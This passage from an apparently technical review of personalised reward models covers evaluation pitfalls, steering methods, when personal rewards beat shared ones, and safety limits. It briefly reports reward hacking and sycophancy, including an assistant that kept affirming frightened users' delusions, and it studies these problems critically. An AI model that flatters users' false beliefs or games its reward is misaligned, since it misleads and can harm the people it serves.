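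Similarity to the user's own text depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and BLEU picked the same best answer in only 12% to 37% of pools of 64 answers. In *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a change to one headline-writing system raised its ROUGE-1 score by 5%, while four measures designed to detect personalisation rose by 11% to 19% on the same outputs. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* points out that comparing texts by meaning, as BERTScore does, doesn't remove the problem that a prompt can have several equally good answers.

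### From reward accuracy to policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues compared shared reward models with several personal ones, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL. They trained the shared parts on one group of users, then adapted each model to new users.

| Dataset | New users | Choices per new user | Weights in reward model | Weights in base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 31 | 100 | 135 million | 135 million to 1.7 billion |
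| PRISM (conversations) | 139 | 14.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| Pref-LaMP (paper titles) | 126 | 49.2 | 0.5 billion | 0.5 to 7 billion |

They tuned λ separately for every trained reward model, because even two training runs of the same method can produce rewards of different sizes.

On TLDR, most reward models predicted choices fairly well but gave poor rankings when combined with the base model.

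| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, smallest base model | Policy accuracy, largest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Small network for each user | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Shared | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| None (base model alone) | n/a | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe is the clear success. It raised policy accuracy to about 81% with all three base models, which scored between 62% and 65% on their own. PAL had the highest reward accuracy, 87.0%, but its design did not support this kind of decoding.

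LoRe's policy accuracy stayed close to its reward accuracy with every base model it guided, so the reward probably decided most of the rankings. This does not show that LoRe would write good summaries, because Rezk and colleagues chose λ on TLDR to maximise policy accuracy, and a very high λ can give correct rankings while ruining the text. They evaluated generated text only on Pref-LaMP.

Across the methods, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 with the smallest base model, 0.08 with the middle one and 0.09 with the largest. A τ of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.08, the more accurate of two reward models also has the higher policy accuracy 54% of the time, compared with about 65% at 0.31. These estimates are imprecise because only eight reward models had both figures, and chance alone would often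 produce values as large as 0.3, positive or negative.

Guided decoding may score below the base model partly because the two scores are calculated differently. The base model's score averages log-probabilities over tokens, while the guided score sums them. Each token's log-probability is negative, so a sum favours shorter answers. With the smallest base model, GenARM and a version of the shared reward that averages over tokens both had a policy accuracy of 53.1%, although their reward accuracies were 54% and 39%. Their rewards probably had almost no effect, in which case the base model would score about 53% under the summed formula, compared with 62% under the averaged one.

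On PRISM, the shared reward model had the highest reward accuracy (77.9%), and PReF had the highest of the personal models (74.3%). VPL had a reward accuracy of 68.4%. Its policy accuracy was slightly higher than the shared model's on the two smaller base models and slightly lower on the two larger ones. Rezk and colleagues call this a complete inversion of the ranking, which is an overstatement because the policy accuracies differ by at most two points.

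These PRISM figures come from one test comparison per new user, 139 in all, so each has a margin of error of about seven or eight points. On the full test set, the shared model's reward accuracy fell to 64.5% and PReF's to 62.7%, which halved the gap. Rezk and colleagues did not recompute policy accuracy on the full set because of the expense.

### What the models wrote

Pref-LaMP tests generated text directly. It uses researchers' abstracts and titles from the LaMP-5 dataset. For each abstract, the researcher's own title is the chosen answer, and the title of a different paper with a similar abstract is the rejected one. In an early version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could recognise them as machine-written without learning anything about preferences.

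The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter base model. ROUGE-1 ranges from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how often each reward model scored titles generated with its guidance higher than ordinary ones.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Self-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | n/a | n/a | 45.46 | n/a |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 69.1% | 45.96 | 99.9% |
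| Shared reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.91 | 84.4% |
| GenARM (shared) | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.17 | 99.8% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 45.97 | 73.7% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 41.07 | 96.3% |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.82 | 55.5% |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.57 | 48.4% |
| Random examples in the prompt | n/a | 74.7% | 47.42 | n/a |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | n/a | n/a | 48.90 | n/a |

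PReF predicted choices barely better than chance, but titles generated with PReF scored within 0.2 points of those generated with a shared reward that had 85% accuracy. The reward with the highest policy accuracy produced some of the worst titles. Across the methods, none of the three ranking measures predicted ROUGE-1, and their correlations with it were between −0.19 and −0.02 over the four sizes of base model.

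How Pref-LaMP builds its pairs may explain much of this. A reward model can pick the real title by checking which one fits the abstract, without any information about the author's taste, and the shared models' 85% accuracy suggests that this works well. But the base model already writes titles that fit the abstract, so selecting for fit adds little during decoding. Pref-LaMP therefore shows that accuracy on these pairs doesn't carry over to writing, but it is weaker evidence about a reward model that has accurately learned someone's style.

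The shared reward, LoRe and a per-user network all scored within 0.05 of each other at 7 billion weights, about half a point above ordinary generation. This small gain may come from the decoding rule rather than the rewards. ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, and *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) reports that ROUGE varies significantly with the sampling temperature. The published results include no run with λ = 0, which would separate the two effects.

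Some of the worst averages come from unstable training. The standard deviation between training runs is 14 points for VPL, which averages 37.57, and 8 points for the alternating version of LoRe. An operator who checked the text could discard a failed run, so the averages understate what these methods can do.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the same reward model guides decoding and scores the output. Decoding favours text with a high reward, so the reward goes up whether or not the user would like the result.

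Even a useless reward model can look good when it is used to judge the text it selected. If a reward model scores texts at random, and an operator uses it to pick the highest-scoring of ten answers and then to compare that answer with an eleventh, the picked answer wins 91% of the time. The eleventh wins only if it has the highest score of all eleven.

On Pref-LaMP, the shared reward model scored the titles it had guided higher 99.9% of the time, but guidance raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point. The version averaged over tokens scored its guided titles higher 84.4% of the time, even though guidance lowered ROUGE-1 by 6.5 points. The rise in average reward that Khanov and colleagues reported for ARGS was circular in the same way, because the reward model that guided the text also scored it.

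Reward accuracy and policy accuracy both use existing answers and a person's choice, so they are not circular in this sense. Their weakness is that guided text may be unlike any of the answers in the test.

Cai and colleagues expect reward hacking to be worse for personal rewards, because a model fitted to a few narrow choices is more likely to be wrong. The win rates on Pref-LaMP don't settle this. Most personal rewards gave the text they guided the higher score less often than the shared rewards did, but they may just have changed the text less.

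### How far these results reach

The reward models in the study are small. One with 0.5 billion parameters guided a base model fourteen times its size, whereas Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for GenARM. Larger reward models might judge unfinished text better. Rezk and colleagues point out that GenARM, which learns a reward for each token, had the same problems as the other methods, so errors in judging unfinished text may not fully explain those problems. However, they tested GenARM only with a shared reward model of the same small size.

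Rezk and colleagues also changed some of the methods. PReF's original code scores a pair of answers, so they rewrote it to score one answer at a time. The two versions are mathematically equivalent once trained. On PRISM, however, the original learned from 90,450 simulated choices, with many users judging each pair, while the rewritten version learned from about 27,000 real choices, with almost no overlap in the pairs users judged. This is a more realistic test, but PReF relies on that overlap for its starting values.

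The alternating version of LoRe originally started from a strong pretrained reward model, but the study replaced it with a small one trained from scratch. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its published PRISM results, because of a data preparation problem. That may explain why later reruns of LoRe scored 8 to 11 points lower than the original paper reported.

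Title writing was the only generation task. A title is about ten words long, and the abstract determines most of its content, which leaves little room for personal style. Emails and reviews leave more room, but they are also longer, so more errors in guidance can accumulate. It is therefore hard to predict whether personal rewards would do better on them.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest evidence comes from Best-of-N, which Rezk and colleagues ruled out as too slow. Zhang and He improved paper titles from the same source by choosing among 30 complete answers, and Ma and colleagues did so with 64, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model as Rezk and colleagues. Both groups trained their selectors to predict how similar an answer is to the user's text, rather than which answer would be chosen over another. Their success suggests that the problem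 lies partly in the training target and in scoring partial answers, and that a learned score can still be useful.

### A benchmark that reports the opposite

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Personalized RewardBench*, they present a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark as a reliable predictor of how well it will steer a language model.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions from real users, each with a rubric of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human raters scored the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of five for meeting the rubric, and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. Both scored above four on factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

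Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It had no information about the user, because the main test leaves out user profiles, but it could still beat chance because rubrics often include things most people would want. In one example, the user needed advice on communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible general answer would cover. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, by up to 0.7 points for helpfulness. When given the actual rubric, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time.

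Information about the user was hard to use. Adding the user's past questions directly to the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Results improved when a separate model first turned the history into a predicted rubric, much as P-GenRM does. Among the fine-tuned personal reward models, PAL scored close to 50%, but Ma, Gao and colleagues had to redesign it because each user in the benchmark asks only one question.

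To test the link with generation, they had six general reward models choose among 16 answers from a base model with 0.5 billion parameters. A larger language model then scored the chosen answers against the user's rubric. Ordinary answers scored 0.136 on average.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rubric score of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion weights | 70.9% | 0.226 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 |
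| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.189 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 |

The most accurate reward model chose the best answers, but the least accurate one came second. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26, and it was 0.37 when Ma, Gao and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning instead. The older benchmarks they tested had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers call the rankings robust because each accuracy comes from hundreds of questions, but that doesn't make up for having so few models.

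The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On TLDR, Rezk and colleagues found Kendall's τ values of 0.08 to 0.31. The same measure would be 0.20 for the table above and 0.33 for reinforcement learning. The studies also used different methods. Ma, Gao and colleagues applied general reward models, without user profiles, to complete answers and counted how many of the user's needs each answer met. Rezk and colleagues used reward models fitted to individuals, applied most of them to fragments, and measured overlap with a title the user had written. A reward model could help to choose an answer that covers the right points but be unable to guide its wording.

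### Examples in the prompt

The best method on Pref-LaMP was in-context learning, which needed no reward model. It added eight of the user's past choices to the base model's prompt, selected either at random or by similarity to the new abstract. The table shows ROUGE-1 for each size of base model.

| Weights in base model | No personalisation | Shared reward | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
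|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.32 | 41.37 | 38.17 | 39.95 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.83 | 45.47 | 43.09 | 43.96 |
| 3 billion | 44.86 | 45.14 | 45.63 | 46.82 |
| 7 billion | 45.46 | 45.96 | 47.42 | 48.90 |

Retrieved examples made little difference or did harm with the two smaller models, but they beat every reward model with the two larger ones. Using more than eight examples improved the scores further. Rezk and colleagues therefore advise operators to use retrieved examples with any base model of at least 3 billion parameters.

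The examples contain the user's actual titles, so the base model can directly copy a habit such as using a colon or question mark. A reward model compresses the same titles into a score, which the decoder can use only to choose among words that are already likely under the base model.

Some of the 3.4-point gain at 7 billion weights may not come from personalisation. Random examples account for 2.0 points, and some of that could come from showing the model what academic titles look like. Retrieval adds 1.5 points, and a similar earlier paper may supply technical terms that the new title shares. The study did not test the model with another researcher's examples, which would have separated these effects.

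Examples help only if the base model can use them, and larger models do not always manage this. When Wu and colleagues added past product reviews to Llama2-7B's prompt, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.314 to about 0.30. Past reviews raised the score of a smaller model, already trained on the task, from 0.260 to 0.328.

Rezk and colleagues compared examples with rewards but did not combine them. Ma and colleagues in effect combined the two. Their prompts for generating titles already contained three items retrieved from the user's history, and choosing among the resulting answers still brought an improvement.

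### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the base model as it writes. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates these changes from the user's history. The base model reads a past question and the user's recorded answer twice, first with other relevant texts by the same user in the prompt and then with texts by someone else. Its internal states while reading the answer the second time are subtracted from those the first time to give a steering vector. If the first states were (0.4, 0.9) and the second were (0.1, 1.0), the vector would be (0.3, −0.1).

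For each past interaction, the method, FleetPilot, stores a pair of such vectors taken from two points inside one layer of the network. For a new question, it finds the most similar past interactions, averages their vectors and adds the result to the model's state at the same two points. It requires no training or reward model.

Du and colleagues tested whether accurate personal reward models produce better text, using 200 users per dataset and including retrieved examples in every prompt. SynthesizeMe, the reward method in the comparison, evaluates candidate answers against a description of the user.

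| Method | Headlines (ROUGE-1) | Abstracts (ROUGE-1) | Personal web tasks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.143 | 0.350 | 60.2% |
| Examples in the prompt, best number | 0.167 | 0.377 | 84.2% |
| Examples and SynthesizeMe | 0.167 | 0.391 | 82.8% |
| Examples and best other steering method | 0.171 | 0.395 | 85.0% |
| Examples and FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement on the web tasks came from the examples, but on abstracts steering added almost as much as the examples did. A reward-based method also improved abstracts, so a reward can still help when examples are available. FleetPilot needed little data. With about six past texts per user, it scored 0.392 on abstracts, compared with 0.397 with half of each user's history. It added 6% to 16% to the running time and less than a megabyte of storage per user.

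*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards a person's opinions instead of their writing style. An encoder turns the person's survey answers into 32 numbers that represent their values. A second network turns these numbers into a steering vector for multiple-choice questions, or into 16 artificial tokens at the start of the prompt for free text. The base model stays frozen.

In the free-text test, the model wrote opinions for 686 people it had not seen in training, and another language model judged which side each text took. VISTA's texts matched the person's own survey answer 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than ordinary or prompted texts. Only 1.2 points of this gain came from using the individual's own values, since VISTA did nearly as well with the average person's values for everyone. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the person held the majority view.

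In 78% of the prompted texts, the model recited the person's general beliefs about the world, often straying from the question, compared with 0.9% under VISTA. A model can therefore repeat information from the prompt that should only influence its answer.

VISTA still uses a preference model during training, though it doesn't need to run it during decoding. This model predicts each person's choices and selects the texts that the free-text version learns to imitate, so its errors can affect what the base model writes. Both steering methods also need access to the base model's internals, while examples in the prompt work with almost any model.

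## When a personal reward beats a shared one

A shared reward is wrong for a given user to the extent that the user's preferences differ from the average. A personal reward avoids this error but is less reliable because it is based on a few noisy choices. It is more likely to beat the shared reward the more users disagree and the more choices each of them has made.

### Bias against noise

Suppose an operator wants to estimate one number per user, such as how much more that user rewards a formal answer than a casual one. Across users, this number follows a normal distribution with variance V = 0.25. Each observation equals the user's true number plus normal noise with variance S = 4. Both variances are illustrative.

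The shared estimate gives everyone the population average. If enough people contributed to make that average precise, its mean squared error is V = 0.25, no matter how many observations a user supplies. The personal estimate averages the user's own n observations and has a mean squared error of S/n. The two errors are equal at n = S/V = 16.

The operator can also mix the user's own average with the population average. The best mixture gives the user's average a weight of n / (n + S/V) and the population average the rest, and its error is 1 / (1/V + n/S).

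| Observations | Weight on the user's own average | Shared error | Personal error | Error of best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.050 |

At 16 observations, the mixed estimate has half the error of either estimate alone. With only four, it stays close to the population average. If that average is 1.0 and the user's four observations average 2.0, the mixed estimate is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.2. Meta Reward Modeling has a similar effect because it takes only a limited step from shared starting weights.

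The break-even point depends heavily on how much users disagree. If the variance between users were 1 instead of 0.25, 4 observations would be enough for the personal estimate to break even, and if the variance were 0.0625, 64 would be needed.

These errors are averages over users, and the errors for individuals can be very different. For someone whose true number is 1 away from the average, the shared estimate has a squared error of 1, so a personal estimate does better after four observations. For someone only 0.1 away, it would take 400. The mixture can also be less accurate than a personal estimate for unusual users. With 16 observations, its expected error for the first person is 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the personal estimate.

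Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, prove a more general result about many clients who each hold their own data. If the clients have similar amounts of data, the threshold for the squared differences between their best models is on the order of one over the number of observations per client. Below the threshold, no method can improve on the worst-case error of one pooled model by more than a constant factor, and above it the same is true of separate models. The normal example fits this result, because the mixture never has less than half the error of the better single estimate. The theorem also suggests training both kinds of model and keeping the one with the lower error on held-out data.

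The theorem describes users only by their distance from a common centre. If each user's tastes are also a combination of a few shared components, as PReF and LoRe assume, far fewer choices per person can be enough.

### Disagreement and wavering

Knowing the user helps when users disagree with each other, but not when each user's own choices vary, though both can produce the same overall split of choices. If three quarters of users always choose formal answers and the rest always choose casual ones, knowing the user raises the share of satisfied requests from 75% to 100%. If every user chooses formal answers 75% of the time, the share stays at 75%.

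A personal reward improves the choice between two answers only when users prefer different ones. A difference in how strongly they prefer the same answer isn't enough. If half the users choose the formal answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, the formal answer is still the best choice for both groups.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested how the benefit of a personal reward depends on disagreement between raters. They simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and varied how often raters had the same likes. They fitted a factorised reward to the raters' choices and tested it on 500 new users. As the raters' tastes became more alike, the shared reward became more accurate and the personal reward's advantage shrank.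 Thirty choices from a new user were enough to adapt the reward well.

With only ten choices, the personal rewards predicted about 70% of preferences correctly. A second version took its components from a reward model trained without information about which rater made each choice, and did no better than the shared reward. Averaging the raters had apparently removed the differences needed to fit weights for new users. Two general-purpose models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at chance when given the ten choices in their prompts.

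The simulated users fit the method's assumptions because each one's preferences are a weighted sum of features. In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. The personal reward matched or beat the shared one in most cases, but only after they had limited the data to examples on which at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

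### Eight methods and three levels of disagreement

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting preferences on three datasets. They measured disagreement by the share of answer pairs on which at least one user dissented, and by the share on which at least 30% of users opposed the majority. They also checked how often a majority vote matched each user's own choice.

| Measure | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
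|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 simulated | 5 annotators |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs with at least 30% opposed | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Majority vote's accuracy, lowest and highest user | 51% and 59% | 33% and 93% | 81% and 87% |

Two of the eight methods do not adapt to individual users. One uses an existing reward model unchanged, and the other trains a shared model on everyone's choices. Of the other six, PRM learns a list of numbers for each user together with a reward model that all users share. GPO trains a small network across many users to predict a person's preferences from a few examples. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets.

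| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID added to the input | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| PRM | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Dong and colleagues report that methods differ by up to 36% when users strongly disagree. This corresponds to the gap on P-SOUPS between two personal methods, PRM and the model that receives only a user ID. The shared model could do no better than chance on that dataset, which was designed so that users' preferences conflict. Learning across users scored up to six percentage points higher than training a separate model for each user.

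On TL;DR, the only dataset with human judgements, PRM beat the shared model by four points, while the separate models scored two points below the shared model. Personal tastes cannot explain most of the shared model's errors, because a majority vote matches each annotator at least 81% of the time and the shared model was right only 64% of the time. The shared model could improve much more by predicting the majority vote well than by distinguishing between annotators.

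The ranking of the methods changed with the size of the training set. With 1,000 samples on TL;DR, separate models reached 56% and the shared model 59%, as expected if noise outweighs bias. With the same number on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and PRM only 55%, but PRM overtook them at 10,000 samples. When users hold opposite views, a method that learns from all of them at once may need more data to tell their preferences apart.

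One PersonalLLM user disagreed with the majority on two thirds of pairs. The shared model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. PRM reached 57% and a separate model 71%, although PRM had the better average across users. As with the mixture in the normal example, sharing information across users improved predictions for most people but pulled the predictions for an unusual user towards the majority's preferences.

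Dong and colleagues also tested new users on PersonalLLM.

| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Separate models trained on the full dataset reached 85%, and GPO came close with 30 comparisons. Further training the shared model on one person's choices made it slightly worse, even with 300 choices. GPO may not do as well with other populations, since it scored only 51% on P-SOUPS with users it had already seen. Simulated users also never contradict themselves, so 30 comparisons from them are more informative than 30 from a person.

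### The personalisation tax

Fitting a reward model to preferences can damage what it learned before. Dong and colleagues call this the personalisation tax. They started from a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
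|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, before fine-tuning | 51% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, shared | 49% | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS, separate for each user | 66% | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| PersonalLLM, before fine-tuning | 62% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| PersonalLLM, shared | 73% | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| PersonalLLM, separate for each user | 77% | 88% | 83% | 94% |

Dong and colleagues summarise the tax as a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. In their detailed results, however, the separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and their 20-point drop was on chat. The shared model lost more on every test, including 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning with P-SOUPS. The separate models lost nothing on TL;DR.

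The loss of old abilities therefore seems to come mainly from fine-tuning on narrow or contradictory preferences, whether the model is personal or shared. On P-SOUPS, the shared model was trained on opposite labels for the same answers, so it lost old abilities without learning anything new.

These scores also measure the reward model, not the text a steered base model would write. The unchanged base model may still avoid unsafe answers. But a reward model that can no longer detect unsafe answers will not steer the base model away from them, so some designs keep safety out of the personal part of the reward.

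### When users are diverse enough to learn from

A factorised reward also depends on learning good shared components from people's choices. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) examines which differences between users make it possible to learn them.

If every user gave equal weight to two components of the reward, such as brevity and warmth, their choices would depend only on the sum of the two scores. A model could then wrongly credit a point to warmth instead of brevity without changing anyone's reward, so no number of choices could separate the two components. If some users care more about brevity and others more about warmth, the same mistake changes the model's predictions, and users' choices can reveal it.

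Kang's condition is that the users' weights together cover every direction in the components that could change someone's best answer. Covering all directions is the simplest way to meet it, and this takes at least as many users as components, with weights that are not combinations of one another. Demographic variety doesn't help if everyone weighs the components alike.

The theorem measures success by regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends its own top-scoring answer instead of the user's true favourite. If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its current estimate has bounded regret, meaning its total loss never exceeds a fixed amount. If the condition fails, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of requests. A logarithmic loss would double between the thousandth request and the millionth.

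For choices recorded in advance, the number needed to reduce expected regret to ε grows in proportion to ln(1/ε). If cutting the regret from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 500 more choices, cutting it again to 0.001 takes about another 500. If the number grew in proportion to 1/ε instead, each tenfold cut would take ten times as many choices in total.

The assumptions are strong. The set of users is finite, their rewards are linear in the components, and each user's best answer beats the second best by at least a fixed margin. Kang presents diversity as necessary for both results, but the formal statement about recorded choices doesn't require it. This makes sense for a fixed set of users, because if none of them distinguishes brevity from warmth, confusing the two does them no harm. It would harm a newcomer who cares only about warmth, but the theorem doesn't cover newcomers.

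The evidence for the theorem comes from simulations, none of which includes a population that fails the condition. In the main simulation, ten users made 400,000 choices in total, and most of the loss occurred in the first half. So even with bounded regret, each person may have to make thousands of choices before mistakes become rare.

For newcomers, a more relevant result is Barreto and colleagues' bound on how far a reward model's error on the whole population can exceed its training error. Adding raters drives this bound towards zero, but adding choices from the same raters does not, because those raters may not represent everyone else. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when each choice comes from a different rater. In practice, each rater probably has to make several choices, since a single choice cannot show which tastes occur together.

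Kang wrote the theorem partly to explain why PReF and LoRe beat shared rewards in their original papers, while Rezk and colleagues often found no advantage. The diversity of users' preferences is a plausible explanation for some of these results. LoRe did best on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users are designed to be spread across the components. It gained less on TL;DR, where annotators mostly agree, judging by the five Dong and colleagues studied.

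PRISM's participants could be diverse enough to reveal the components, but each person made so few comparisons that the estimates of their weights are very noisy. The theorem also cannot explain why accurate rewards produced poor text in Rezk and colleagues' experiments, because it assumes the system can find and return the top-scoring answer. Nobody has measured whether these datasets meet the condition. Doing so would require knowing users' true weights.

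### Choosing among ten models' answers

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much knowing a user helps when the available answers are already good. They collected ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts and used tastes estimated from Arena votes to choose an answer for each of 1,000 simulated users. Each user has personal weights for accuracy, 13 style features and some properties of the model, such as whether it reasons before answering. The baseline always returns the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value to users.

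| What the system knows when it chooses | Predicted win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|
| Prompt and all ten answers | 54% |
| Prompt, all ten answers and the user's tastes | 65% |
| Prompt only, before any model has answered | 50% |
| Prompt and tastes learned from 40 choices, before any answer | 54% |
| Prompt and the user's tastes, before any answer | 56% |

Including the user's tastes alongside the prompt and answers raised the average gain from 0.25 to 0.81 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so information about the user accounted for 69% of the total. The system with this information chose models with lower benchmark scores on average. Even if each user had to use the same model for every prompt, the best model for 53% of users would differ from the best one for the average user.

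A real system has to learn these tastes. Fradkin and colleagues simulated 200 users who compared two answers in each round. The system started from the average user's tastes and adjusted them after every choice, much like the mixture in the normal example. The first ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap in value between knowing only the prompt and also knowing the user. The next thirty closed about as much again, bringing the total to 58% and the predicted win rate to 60%.

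Stating the user's preferences in Gemini's prompt did about as well as choosing among ten models. The instructions were specific to the person, since answers written for one user did not, on average, benefit another. The comparison depends on how much users value links. If they didn't value links at all, the instructions would win 61% of the time and choosing among models 64%. When the preferences were learned from 40 choices, the instructions kept 63% of their benefit.

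These predicted win rates cannot reveal errors in the estimated tastes, because the study used the same estimates to choose the answers and to score them. For example, the formula gives credit for a link even if the link is broken. The study also concerns routing between models, where every candidate is a finished answer, rather than token-level decoding.

### Conditions for using a personal reward

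A personal reward beats a shared one only when people's preferences differ strongly and those differences are stable. Fradkin and colleagues cannot tell how much of the variation they found is stable, because most Arena votes are not linked to the same voter's other votes.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person chooses a favoured side with the same probability q on both occasions, the expected agreement is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. Even a perfect personal reward would then predict only about 80% of such choices. The sample is too small to estimate this limit precisely, but the results suggest that operators should give strong preferences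 more weight than slight ones.

The operator also needs enough observations from each user. The encouraging results with 30 or 40 comparisons all come from simulations. On PRISM, where real users supplied only a few choices each, gains over a shared reward were mostly small. With so few choices, a system should stay close to the shared reward and move away from it as it collects more. A held-out test can show when personal rewards start to outperform the shared one, but ten choices from one person are too few for a reliable comparison. Operators could instead pool the test results of users with similar amounts of data.

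Finally, the candidate answers have to differ in something the user cares about. When Fradkin and colleagues replaced the ten models' answers with ten from Gemini alone, the gain for a system given information about the user fell from 0.81 to 0.55, while the gain for a system given only the prompt rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32. Variety between models therefore helped only the system that could use it to suit a particular user. Even with suitable candidates, a personal reward can fail because of the collapse and reward hacking that Zhang and He found in Best-of-N.

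Adding personal information to an answer does not always make people prefer it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, one written with personal information from their past conversations and recent lives and one without. When the model was instructed to use relevant memories, they preferred the personal answer 39% of the time and the other 42%, and rated the rest about equal. When it was instructed to use memories wherever possible, they preferred the personal answer 35% of the time and the other 49%.

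## Combining personal rewards with shared limits on safety and accuracy

A personal reward model learns which answers a user picks, but those choices are an incomplete guide to what a system should write. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them to answers that correct them. Some answers also affect third parties. For example, a user who wants abusive messages about a colleague may consistently reward them, and those choices don't reflect the colleague's preferences. Operators can therefore combine the personal reward with limits on safety and accuracy that apply to every user.

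### How a reward for agreement changes the text

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or hopes when the facts or sound judgement contradict it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes it worse. Suppose a question contains a false belief, the base model endorses that belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every endorsement 1 point above every correction. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(λ · reward) then raises the share of endorsements to 54% at λ = 1 and 76% at λ = 2. Best-of-N raises it further because it uses only the ranking of the answers. With ten answers, it returns an endorsement whenever at least one is present, which happens 97% of the time.

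Steering does less damage when the base model rarely endorses the belief. If only 1% of its answers do, the share at λ = 1 is 2.7%, although the highest-scoring of ten answers is still an endorsement almost 10% of the time. A reward that favours corrections on average can also be unsafe, because a few endorsements with very high scores can dominate when steering is strong.

Shapira and colleagues studied shared rewards. A reward fitted to one person could favour agreement more or less than a shared one. Someone who picks agreeable answers would get a reward model that favours agreement, while someone who welcomes correction might get one that disfavours it.

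The harm can be serious. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models optimised for well-being, describes conversations in which frightened users developed delusions and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of offering ordinary explanations.

### Evidence from memory, profiles and prompts

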